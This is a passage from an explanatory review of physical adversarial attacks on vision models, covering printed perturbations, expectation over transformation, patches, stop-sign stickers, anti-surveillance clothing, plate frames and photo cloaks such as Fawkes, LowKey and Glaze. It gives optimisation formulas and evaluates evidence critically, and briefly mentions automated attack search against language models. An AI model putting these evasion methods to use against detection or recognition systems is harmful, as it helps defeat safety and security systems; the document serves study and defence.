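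They also discuss the opposing view that the field is finally studying real security threats instead of a toy problem, and that newer models are harder to attack. They grant that defences may have improved against typical attacks, but see hardly any progress against the worst ones. *Claudini* weakens one of their arguments, that the best attacks on language models come from human experts rather than automated search. But its agents worked toward targets that a program could score, such as making a model output a fixed string of text, so their success doesn't settle how to measure harm.

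## From digital changes to printed objects

The attacks described so far change the numbers that a model receives. An attacker who works through a camera can change only what is in front of it, and the printer, the light and the camera all distort that change before it reaches the model. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels was enough to fool the face-recognition networks tested, but printing and scanning a perturbation altered each pixel by an average of 22.9 levels.

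Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe further obstacles. The distance and angle between a road sign and a camera on a moving car keep changing, as do the light and weather. An attacker can alter the sign but not the background behind it. A change too faint for the camera to record has no effect, and printers can reproduce only some colours.

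### Photographs of printouts

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether ordinary adversarial examples survive printing. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool a network called Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone in normal indoor light. They then cropped the pictures out of the photographs and gave them to the network. Besides FGSM, they tried two attacks that take many small steps. One aimed for any wrong answer and the other for the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table shows the network's accuracy when no pixel value could change by more than 16 of 255 levels:

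| Attack | Unaltered pictures, printed | Altered pictures, digital | Altered pictures, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many steps, any wrong answer | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The attack that fooled the network most often with digital images was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that taking many steps produces subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. In a second test, they used only altered pictures that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence. This helped FGSM, which cut accuracy on the photographs to 5.1%, but with the least-likely-class attack the network classified 87.5% of the photographs correctly, despite having confidently misclassified the digital versions.

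*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures and got a result less favourable to the attacker. Printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the model classified the photographs correctly. When the attacks instead computed their loss from the model's output on photographs of the printouts, they often reduced its accuracy to zero, and the changes were still hard to see.

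### Averaging over conditions

An attacker who can't predict the viewing conditions can prepare for many of them at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their method for this expectation over transformation (EOT). Let x be the original picture, x′ the attacker's version and y the wrong class that the attacker wants. A transformation t turns a picture into what a camera might record, for example by rotating it, darkening it or adding noise. The attacker chooses a distribution T of such transformations and looks for the x′ that maximises

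E over t from T [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term rewards a high probability for class y. The second penalises the visible difference d between the altered and original pictures after the transformation, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Averaging over every possible condition is impossible, so at each step the program draws a random batch of conditions, simulates the resulting pictures and averages their gradients. This favours changes that help in most conditions, because the effects of changes that help in one condition and hurt in another mostly cancel out.

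Suppose the camera photographing the four-pixel slash may be upside down. The slash looks the same after a half turn, but any change to one pixel ends up in the opposite corner. The shortest perturbation that works upright is therefore too weak upside down, just as it was too weak against the second four-pixel classifier. The perturbation (0.05, −0.05, −0.05, 0.05), which follows the average of the gradients for the two positions, brings the score to zero either way up, but its L2 norm is 0.1 instead of 0.095. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work under a wider range of conditions.

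For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface, and t produces an image of the object from a random viewpoint and distance, in random light. The researchers also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of 3D printing. They then printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make Inception v3 output "rifle", and a baseball with one meant to make it output "espresso". They had picked both wrong classes at random. In 100 photographs of each object from various viewpoints, the network labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times and "turtle" only twice. It labelled the baseball "espresso" 59 times and "baseball" 10 times. It classified the same objects correctly when they were printed without the adversarial patterns.

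Two objects are a small sample, and the attackers had full access to the network. A larger test in simulation covered 200 combinations of object and wrong class. On average, the attack produced the chosen class from 83.4% of viewpoints, but the rate was much lower for some combinations.

### Why a visible patch replaces an invisible change

The turtle's pattern covers the whole object and works only on that object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead designed a sticker that an attacker can place in any scene. They used a variant of EOT that averages over background pictures and the sticker's position, size and rotation. The sticker covers only a small part of the picture, but its pixels can take any value, so it is an adversarial example only in a loose sense.

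Brown and colleagues argue that many attackers don't need to hide the change. Many systems run without a person checking each input, and someone who does notice the sticker may take it for art. A large change in one place may also get past defences designed to stop small changes to every pixel.

In their demonstration, a network called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Inserting a picture of a real toaster was much less effective. The researchers argue that a classifier learns to pick the most prominent object because it has to give one label to a picture that may show several things, and that the sticker is more prominent to the network than any real object. The sticker was weaker against a phone app they had not designed it for, and worked only when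 it filled a significant part of the picture.

### Eyeglass frames against face recognition

Face-recognition systems usually work in two stages. Detection finds a face in a picture, and recognition identifies whose face it is. Sharif and colleagues designed eyeglass frames that attacked recognition without disrupting detection.

They trained two networks, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both groups included three of the researchers. For each wearer, they computed a colour pattern that worked across a set of photographs of that person, favouring smooth patterns and printable colours. They printed the patterns on glossy paper for about $0.22 each and attached them to real frames. The wearers then stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly.

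All three avoided being recognised as themselves in 80% to 100% of photographs. The lowest rate was for the only one of them who wore glasses in the training pictures. Against the smaller network, that person needed frames covering about 10% of the picture instead of 6%.

Impersonating a specific person was less reliable. Of six attempts with randomly chosen targets, four succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs and two in 16%. Operators of such systems often reject matches below a confidence threshold. With thresholds that still let the networks accept about 92% of genuine matches, the two weakest attempts never succeeded, and the success rate of one of the others fell from 88% to 48%.

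The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial service, after training it on their set of 10 people. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, each taking an average of 25 to 134 queries, but only with glasses added digitally.

In a separate digital test, Sharif and colleagues tried to hide faces from the Viola–Jones detector, then the most widely used face detector. Changing the pixels of the face hid 19 of 20 faces, but the changes were often obvious. When they first added accessories such as a wig or a winter hat, much smaller changes hid all 20. They point out that avoiding detection suits someone who wants privacy, because it doesn't get anyone else blamed.

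### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes that a passer-by might take for graffiti. They computed the pattern with a method similar to EOT, but they combined simulated conditions with real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles. They wanted to get the output "Speed Limit 45" from a classifier for 17 kinds of American road sign.

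The attack succeeded in every still photograph, taken at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. The researchers then mounted a phone on a car and drove toward the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled. A new pattern made for a second classifier succeeded in 80% of still photographs and 87.5% of sampled video frames.

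These tests covered realistic movement but not the whole task of reading a sign from a car, because the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less precisely, the classifiers gave the chosen wrong answer less often: 70% of the time for the first and 60% for the second.

### Do these attacks fail outside the laboratory?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) doubted that adversarial signs were a threat to cars. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they printed small stop signs with standard perturbations and photographed them at two distances. At half a metre, YOLO, a widely used object detector, found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with a multi-step attack. At one and a half metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the perturbation made almost no difference.

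Lu and colleagues also attached altered signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it. The detector rarely made a mistake, and it mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in only two frames. A car that took a majority vote over many frames would still stop. They asked whether anyone could make an example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they expected the subject to become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

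Their attacks, however, were not designed to handle changes in distance. One pattern, made for a separate sign classifier, had coarser details and worked better from further away. The 3D-printed turtle soon showed that the answer to their question was yes, at least for a classifier.

The same group then raised a different objection, this time to the stop-sign stickers. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), they ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt's pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, whereas a classifier gets a picture already cropped to the sign. The box the detector draws is often slightly off, so an adversarial pattern has to work in many positions within the box. The researchers saw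 little danger in an attack on a sign classifier alone, because cars don't receive pictures already cropped to the sign.

This shows only that Eykholt's stickers did not transfer to two detectors they were not made for, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors are safe. Two months later, members of the group demonstrated successful attacks in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues also report fooling YOLO with an improved version of their method.

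### A patch that hides a person

People are harder to hide than stop signs because they differ in shape, clothing and posture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body. The patch targeted YOLOv2, which gives each possible box an objectness score for how likely the box is to contain any object, and class scores for what kind of object it is.

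The researchers inserted patches digitally into photographs of pedestrians, varying their size, angle, brightness and contrast. They counted how many people the detector still found, out of those it had found without a patch:

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Designed to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Designed to lower the product of both scores | 39.31% |
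| Designed to lower the objectness score | 26.46% |

Lowering the "person" score tended to make the detector label the person as something else, and one patch came to look like a teddy bear. Lowering the objectness score worked better because it suppressed the detection itself.

The evidence for the printed patch is much weaker. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and judged that it seemed to work quite well, but gave no success rate. The patch had to be near the centre of the body, and it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. They suggested printing such patterns on T-shirts, which artists and campaigners have since tried. Researchers have also extended the approach to thermal cameras, as in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026).

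### Tests on commercial cars

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had trained or downloaded. An early exception is *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one car's commercial sign-recognition system in real driving. Its researchers had no access to the system's internals. They called this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

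A study presented in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference, was the first large-scale test of published attacks against commercial traffic-sign recognition systems. Some attacks hide a real sign, and others make the system detect a sign that isn't there. Some worked 100% of the time against particular functions of particular systems, but this did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than expected.

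One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. If a car detects a stop sign in even a few frames, it can keep the sign in memory after failing to detect it in later ones. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must then prevent detection in almost every frame as the car approaches, so a success rate of 85% per frame may not be enough. The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to register a false sign, because the system might retain a sign it detected only briefly.

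## Patterns worn or displayed against surveillance cameras

Artists, hackers and clothing companies have turned physical attacks like these into shirts, car wraps and number-plate frames for people who object to automated surveillance. Several makers have shown that a pattern fools a model they can run themselves, but tests on the cameras that police forces and companies use are rare. In the best-documented test, a wrapped car escaped detection only after the team also covered its windows.

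### Make-up for an outdated detector

The artist Adam Harvey began CV Dazzle in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. Its looks use make-up and hair to disrupt the pattern of light and dark areas that the Viola–Jones detector used to find faces. *CV Dazzle* gives results for five looks against four versions of the detector. Four looks evaded every version, and the first look evaded three. The test pictures resembled passport photographs, and Harvey warns that different lighting would change the outcome.

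Almost every face-recognition system of the time started with Viola–Jones, so one look could defeat many of them. That advantage disappeared when security companies switched to neural networks, between about 2013 and 2016. Since then, Harvey has advised against wearing the five looks. HyperFace, a textile covered in decoy faces that Harvey designed against the same detector, also became obsolete. Harvey never sold the pattern because, according to Harvey's *HyperFace* page, its value as camouflage "was temporary and has now passed".

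Harvey advises readers to dismiss any article about such camouflage that does not name the algorithm the camouflage targets. The advice is still useful because many reports describe clothing as fooling "AI cameras" in general.

### Clothes tuned against YOLO

Later designers mostly tried to hide the whole person from a detector, as Thys and colleagues had done with a printed patch. Researchers from Northeastern University, IBM and MIT put such a pattern on a T-shirt and allowed for how cloth wrinkles as the wearer moves. According to The Daily Dot, their attack succeeded 79% of the time in digital tests and 63% in physical ones. A review of the field quoted by VentureBeat (2020) found that clothing studies rarely varied the wearer's height and weight, or how people wore the clothes.

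Companies now sell similar garments. Cap_able, an Italian studio, makes brightly coloured knitwear that it says leads detectors such as YOLO to classify the wearer as an animal. According to New Atlas, the claim is that the system then never looks for a face to match. This would work only if the system searches for faces just where it has detected people, rather than across the whole image. NtechLab, which sells face-recognition software, responded that its technology works anyway, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. Both companies have products to sell, so neither claim is a substitute for an independent test.

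The Berlin artist Simon Weckert makes a more limited claim for a shirt called Digital Camouflage. In August 2026, German authorities began testing AI-supported cameras around Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and metro stop. MWN Lifestyle (2026), citing the broadcaster Tagesschau, reports that the software looks for dangerous situations and behaviour and does not identify faces. Weckert objects that such software can't pick out a punch without also classifying dancing, hugging and everything else people do in the square.

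The manufacturer of the Berlin system is secret, so Weckert used YOLO as a surrogate because many commercial cameras run some version of it. He started from a random pattern, measured YOLO's confidence score for the presence of a person, changed the pattern to lower that score, and repeated. *Digital Camouflage* (Weckert, 2026) credits an open-source program by Hu and colleagues, who had designed adversarial textures for clothing.

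In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the reporter Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of Weckert's camera while the software drew a green box labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared whenever Koebler held the shirt in front of his body and came back when he took it away. This confirms that the pattern affects the model Weckert tuned it for, but the demonstration used Weckert's own equipment, and Koebler was holding the shirt up, not walking around in it.

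Weckert discusses the shirt's limits as much as his critics do. He told Koebler that he can't claim it works on the cameras at Kottbusser Tor, and he plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. His project page adds that results depend on the model, distance, angle and light, and that the shirt is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity. Some coverage was less careful, such as Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, which says that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt.

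Weckert also presents the uncertainty as part of the work's message. If a piece of fabric can defeat a widely used detector, he asks, how far should a city trust a system that no outsider can test? His question about secrecy is fair whether or not the shirt works in the square. The shirt is weak evidence about the Berlin system itself, because adversarial patterns often fail to transfer to other models and no outsider knows how similar that system is to YOLO.

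### Thirty-one million simulated tests

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity executive from Kansas City, is looking for a single pattern that defeats many models at once. He presented the project, noRecognition, at two security conferences in Las Vegas, Black Hat on August 6, 2026, and DEF CON the next day.

Price, a member of the conference's review board, previewed the first talk, by Swearingen, in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*. Swearingen uses a genetic algorithm to evolve patterns, much as Nguyen and colleagues did with their fooling images. He aims to disrupt person detection, face detection and face recognition at once. Price writes that he tests the patterns on the same model architectures used in Clearview AI, Axon body cameras and Palantir systems, and that he planned to end by defeating ten models live on stage with a printed pattern. Models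 with the same architecture can still have different parameters, so an attack on one may not work on another.

Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). That total shows how widely he searched but not how often the clothes work. The eleven models he tested against were five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of his research. One of the person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera, so an attack on that camera doesn't need a surrogate model.

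In simulation, a garment covering the whole body hid its wearer from the extracted camera model in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. Against YOLOv5, the rate was 90%. The people in the trials were not among those used to design the pattern.

Swearingen's simulations include a control that many earlier demonstrations lacked. A large garment hides the body's outline whatever is printed on it, so he also tests a solid black garment of the same size and subtracts its success rate from the patterned garment's. hamradio.my does not give the black garment's rate for the trials above, so it's unclear how much of the 61.7% is due to the pattern.

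He is still looking for a pattern that works on many models. He told Fast Company Middle East, "I have beat every model I have tested," but a pattern that beats one model often fails on several others. The magazine made a much stronger claim, describing garments "good enough to scramble 11 computer vision models".

A simulation may not capture how cloth folds and stretches as people walk, or how fine detail is lost at a distance. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the results promising but sees "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

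Swearingen asked for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. The first products were neck gaiters, T-shirts and sweatshirts in runs of 50, each with a pattern generated for one person. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train their models on them. This may keep the patterns effective for longer, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to check that they work.

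### The wrapped car

In the project's first public test, Swearingen and the motoring channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose number-plate readers are used across the United States. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, as quoted by TechSpot.

The video that Donut Media later released shows a more mixed result. Carscoops (2026) reports that the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only when its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to lower confidence below that level. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The team then wrapped the windows too, which blocked the driver's view, and the camera did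 not trigger.

This is better evidence than a test on open-source software, because the team used a commercial camera whose model it had not designed. But Carscoops mentions no control like the black garment. Plain vinyl over the windows also makes a car look less like a car, so without a test of plain vinyl, nobody can tell whether the pattern made the difference. Even if it did, the driver could not use the method on the road.

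### Patterns around number plates

A number-plate reader typically uses one model to find the plate in the picture and another to read its characters. An attacker can try to keep the first model from finding the plate, make the second misread it, or fill the resulting database with junk.

Kate Rose, a security researcher and designer, chose the last of these. Her Adversarial Fashion line consists of clothes printed with images of number plates, which she adjusted until an open-source plate reader recognised them, according to *This Shirt Hates Surveillance*. The idea came from a remark by a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that plate readers already pick up picket fences and other junk (The Irish Times). The clothes add false records to the database, but the reader still records real plates.

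Benn Jordan, a YouTuber, developed patterns for a transparent license plate sticker that leave the plate legible to people but are meant to make software misread or miss it. According to The Decoder, the targets are YOLOv8 and OpenALPR, a plate-reading program. The reported results are Jordan's own. When he showed the stickers in Donut Media's video, Carscoops called them only a "potential loophole".

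Jordan's work inspired Scarecrow, a program by Max Harari that generates a grey pattern for a frame *around* the plate. The program computes the pattern with EOT, the method Athalye and colleagues used for their turtle. Harari published Scarecrow as software, not as a research paper. Its documentation, *scarecrow*, reports that the pattern lowered a detector's confidence from 0.84 to 0.00 on one sample plate.

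The "full evasion" in Harari's documentation therefore refers to a result for one plate against one open-source detector, without a physical test. Harari says he has never tried the pattern on a real plate reader and that its effect on Flock's own model is untested. The Blaze (2026) repeated the figure and wrote that Harari's research indicates the method should work on different hardware and models, which goes further than his documentation.

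Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, printed a frame to attack both steps of the open-source reader fast-alpr. They wanted to know what someone with little money or expertise could do, so they spent under $100 and had commercial AI coding assistants write all the software. The pattern was specific to one car, one plate and one reader, and they had full access to the reader's parameters. They photographed the plate from a range of distances and angles, in sunlight, at dusk, and at night both with and without a flash. They expected the flash to be the hardest case, because number plates reflect light back to the camera.

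Under the best conditions, the frame reduced the rate of correct readings by 60%. A second version was designed to make the plate reader output a particular false number, two characters different from the real one, and it succeeded 18% of the time. The researchers argue that the frame is legal in Texas because it covers no part of the plate.

With a 60% reduction in correct readings, a driver who passes several cameras would probably still be recorded. Suppose a plate reader would otherwise read the plate correctly every time, so that with the frame it does so in 40% of photographs. If the driver passes ten such cameras, and each takes one photograph independently of the others, the chance that none of them reads the plate is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The frame would only leave gaps in the database's record of the driver's journeys. A commercial reader whose parameters the attacker doesn't know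 would probably be harder to fool.

### What a missed detection does not hide

Most of these patterns are meant to stop software from detecting a person, car or plate. If they work, the software doesn't send an alert or add an entry to a searchable index, the two things many opponents of surveillance most want to prevent. The camera still records the scene, as TechSpot notes about noRecognition. Anyone who keeps the video can watch it later or run a newer model on it, and a pattern tuned against one version of YOLO may not work against a later one.

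The patterns can also attract people's attention. Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, says that someone wearing Weckert's design "sticks out like the proverbial sore thumb". Carscoops thought the wrapped Yaris would be easy to pick out of a million cars. A guard may need only a description such as "the man in the pink and green shirt" to find the wearer.

Surveillance systems often use more than one clue. Plate readers may also record a car's make, model and bumper stickers, according to Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025), so a driver with an unreadable plate may still be traceable. Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras use details such as wheels and heat as well as a vehicle's general shape. Printed ink does little against a thermal camera. RAND, a research institute, studied such attacks in a military setting and found that combining several types of sensor and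 several image resolutions reduces the risk.

Finally, a shirt such as Weckert's leaves the face uncovered, and a system can run a face detector on the whole picture even when its person detector has found nobody.

### Disguises tested on people

*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few independent tests of what hides a face when people walk in front of live cameras. The researchers asked product designers how they would avoid recognition, without telling them how the software works. The designers came up with 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 of them in the laboratory, and 19 worked. Most of the make-up failed, and so did masks that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible.

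The researchers developed the successful ideas into seven disguises and had 39 people wear them while walking toward a camera at a well-lit gate. The disguises included safety goggles, a hat with lights under the brim, and snoods, which are tubes of thin printed fabric pulled up over the face. The table shows how many people one of the best open-source systems identified correctly when its database also contained 3,000 strangers:

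| Disguise | White participants (22) | Brown participants (9) | Black participants (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% | 88% |
| Safety goggles | 24% | 11% | 12% |
| Snood printed with lines | 20% | 75% | 12% |
| Snood printed with crosses | 68% | 75% | 75% |
| Hat, lights on | 24% | 89% | 75% |

The goggles were the most reliable disguise, although they have no computed pattern. The team added them after one researcher's phone failed to unlock for someone wearing a dusty pair. The print on a snood also affected the results, at least for white and Black participants, even though nobody had optimised it against a model.

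The groups were so small that 12% of the Black participants is one person. Still, the lighted hat shows why VentureBeat's point about varied test subjects matters, because someone who tested it only on white people would have concluded that it worked. The researchers explain that its light washed out the nose and facial outline of white participants but illuminated the faces of Black participants, which could make them easier to recognise.

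Petrelli and colleagues used only open-source software, to keep control of the participants' data, and they acknowledge that commercial systems perform better. The open-source systems improved substantially between 2021 and 2024, so a disguise that worked at the start of the project might have failed by the end.

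## Altering pictures before they are published

Companies often build face-recognition systems and image generators from pictures they find on the web, so people can try to disrupt these systems by altering their photographs before putting them online. The alteration, known as a cloak, is a form of poisoning. A cloaked photograph of Alice still shows her and has her name on it, but a model trained on it learns the wrong features for her face. If the cloak works, the model later fails to recognise her in unaltered photographs.

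### A cloak for one face

A face-recognition system usually starts with a feature extractor, a network that turns each face into a list of numbers called features. Photographs of the same person get similar features. To identify a new face, the system can look for the known face with the closest features.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, described a free program that takes advantage of this. Let x be a photograph of Alice, x_T a photograph of some other person T, and Φ the feature extractor. The program looks for the perturbation δ that solves

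minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) subject to |δ| < ρ

where Dist is the Euclidean distance between two lists of features. The limit ρ applies to a measure of how different two pictures look to a person, instead of the L2 or L-infinity norm. The calculation is much like a targeted attack on a classifier, except that the target is a position among the features and not a class.

For Alice, the process goes as follows:

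1. The program picks several people at random from a public collection of faces, averages each one's features, and chooses as T the person least like Alice.
2. It pairs each of Alice's photographs with one of T's and adjusts the pixels over 1,000 steps, until the features are close to T's. To a person, the photograph still shows Alice.
3. Alice posts the cloaked photographs. A company collects them and stores their features under her name.
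4. A street camera later records Alice's real face, and the company's system looks for a match.

Suppose there are only two features. Alice's real face is at (4, 1), T is at (−4, 3), and a stranger called Bob is at (3, −2). The cloaks have moved Alice's published photographs to (−3, 3). The street camera's picture of Alice is at (4, 1). That is about 7.3 from the stored "Alice" and 3.2 from Bob, so the system outputs "Bob".

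The company's database has to include somebody like Bob, but it doesn't have to include T. When Shan and colleagues tested a model that could recognize only two people, cloaks protected the user 68% of the time. With more than six people, the rate was above 99%.

A company may also train a network from scratch on the cloaked photographs. The cloak then works only if the network learns from changes that people can't see. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues had shown that networks can do this. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a similar result for faces. A model trained on photographs altered by at most 8/255 per pixel recognised the protected people only 8% of the time.

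### Fawkes and LowKey

The protection rate is the share of a person's unaltered photographs that a system fails to recognise. In Shan and colleagues' tests, the rate was 100% when Fawkes and the tracker used the same feature extractor. Cloaks worked less well against trackers that used other extractors, so the researchers computed the cloaks with adversarially trained extractors, which raised the rate to between 95% and 100%.

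They also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one team member to three commercial services and tested each service on 32 unaltered ones. Ordinary cloaks gave protection rates of 100% against Microsoft, 34% against Amazon and 0% against Face++. Cloaks computed on an adversarially trained extractor gave 100% against all three.

A larger test by Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, contradicted these results. They objected that the Fawkes tests had used very few photographs and had counted only the system's first guess, while police often look through a list of candidates. Their own tool, also called LowKey, pushes a photograph's features as far as possible from their original position, rather than towards those of a target person. It does this in four recognition networks at once, both with and without blurring the picture, and penalises visible changes.

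They cloaked the stored photographs of 100 people in a collection of 530 celebrities. For Amazon's service, they added a million pictures of strangers. The table shows how often each service recognised the 100 people in new photographs:

| Service and test | Stored photographs unaltered | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first guess | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among 50 guesses | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
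| Microsoft, first guess | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Cherepanova and colleagues were promoting LowKey, a rival to Fawkes, but they ran Fawkes from its makers' code at its strongest setting. A test on 100 people is also better evidence than a test on one. LowKey evidently worked very well against the commercial systems of early 2021.

### A published picture cannot be changed later

Alice can't change the cloak on a photograph that a company has already copied, whereas the maker of an adversarial shirt can print a new pattern when a camera gets a new model. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this makes cloaking hopeless in the long run. The cloak has to fool every model that anyone trains on the photograph for as long as Alice still looks like it, while the company needs only one model that the cloak doesn't fool.

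They tested two ways a company could get such a model. In the first, adaptation, the company uses public cloaking tools to cloak photographs of other people, then trains its feature extractor to treat the cloaked and original versions alike. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, because Alice can no longer change the perturbation on her photograph in response to the model. Before adaptation, the model misidentified 8% of unprotected people's photographs and between 55% and 77% of cloak users' photographs. Afterwards, its error rate for cloak users was no higher than for anyone else.

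The second way is to wait for a newer feature extractor that the altered pictures don't fool. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, had a substantial effect only on the extractor it was designed to fool. An update in April 2021 caused errors 100% of the time on its new target and also fooled several older extractors, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces, which got only 16% of LowKey users' photographs wrong. CLIP had come out in the same month as LowKey.

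Updating the tool doesn't restore protection that a user has lost. The researchers cloaked half of a person's photographs with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one. The extractor that the new version had fooled every time then made errors only 6% of the time, because it could match new pictures to the photographs with the old cloak.

The same decline appears outside face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made adversarial examples against four ImageNet networks from 2015 and tested the altered pictures on later networks. A network from December 2015 had the right label among its top five answers for 36% of the pictures, and one from October 2020 did for 86%.

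Another problem is that friends, employers and newspapers may publish uncloaked photographs of the same person. In the Fawkes tests, the protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's pictures were uncloaked. Shan and colleagues suggested creating a second online account, with someone else's pictures altered to resemble the user's real features. This kept the protection rate above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's pictures were uncloaked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that a company can use pictures posted before cloaking tools existed. They found that even one uncloaked photograph could greatly weaken the protection.

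A cloak may also attract attention. A detector trained on examples from the tools identified cloaked photographs with 99.8% accuracy, and the researchers warn that police could take an interest in people who use the tools. They worry most about people who trust the cloak and so publish photographs they would otherwise have kept offline.

These experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photographs with only one cloak user at a time, which may have made the company's task easier, but usually all of that user's pictures were cloaked, which unrealistically favours the user. A cloak may still hinder someone who uses an old model and makes no effort to adapt, but Alice can't know who has her photographs or what model they will run on them in five years. The makers of Fawkes wrote that they were "under no illusion" that it was future-proof. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people who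 want protection need laws restricting face recognition.

### Glaze and the imitation of style

Anyone can train an image generator such as Stable Diffusion a little further on about 20 of an artist's works and get a model that produces new pictures in that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, found that this took less than 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card. They built a tool to prevent it at the same University of Chicago laboratory that developed Fawkes.

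Cloaks for faces and for paintings both work because a small perturbation to a picture can greatly change the features a model extracts from it. Image generators, like classifiers, contain a feature extractor, which turns their training pictures into features. A cloaked painting is not an adversarial example in the strict sense, because a generator outputs a picture instead of a class and so can't misclassify anything.

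Cloaking a painting is harder than cloaking a face. A face recogniser's features mainly describe identity, but an image generator has to rebuild the whole picture from its features, so they also describe objects, positions and colours. Fawkes and LowKey worked poorly on paintings, even with clearly visible perturbations, because much of the allowed change went into features unrelated to style.

Glaze avoids this by first using a generator to repaint the artist's picture x in another style T, such as Van Gogh's, with the same content. If Ω(x, T) is the repainted version, the program solves

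minimise Dist(Φ(Ω(x, T)), Φ(x + δ)) subject to |δ| < p

The two pictures show the same scene, so the perturbation mostly has to change features related to style. The artist publishes x + δ, which still looks like the original. A generator trained on such pictures learns to associate the artist's name with a style closer to Van Gogh's.

A cloak that only partly works can still protect an artist against a generator. The generator's output changes continuously, so moving a picture part of the way towards another style can produce an awkward mixture of the two that is useless as an imitation. A classifier, by contrast, may still name a face correctly if the cloak moves it only part of the way.

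Shan and colleagues imitated 4 living and 195 historical artists and asked artists to judge a sample of the results. For the living artists, the judges considered the protection successful in 94.3% of ratings with Glaze and 4.6% without it. The rate was 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures had cloaks. It stayed above 85% when the imitator tried to counteract the cloak with added noise, compression or image-cleaning software. An imitation that was merely ugly also counted as a failure in these ratings. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post pictures with the standard amount of perturbation.

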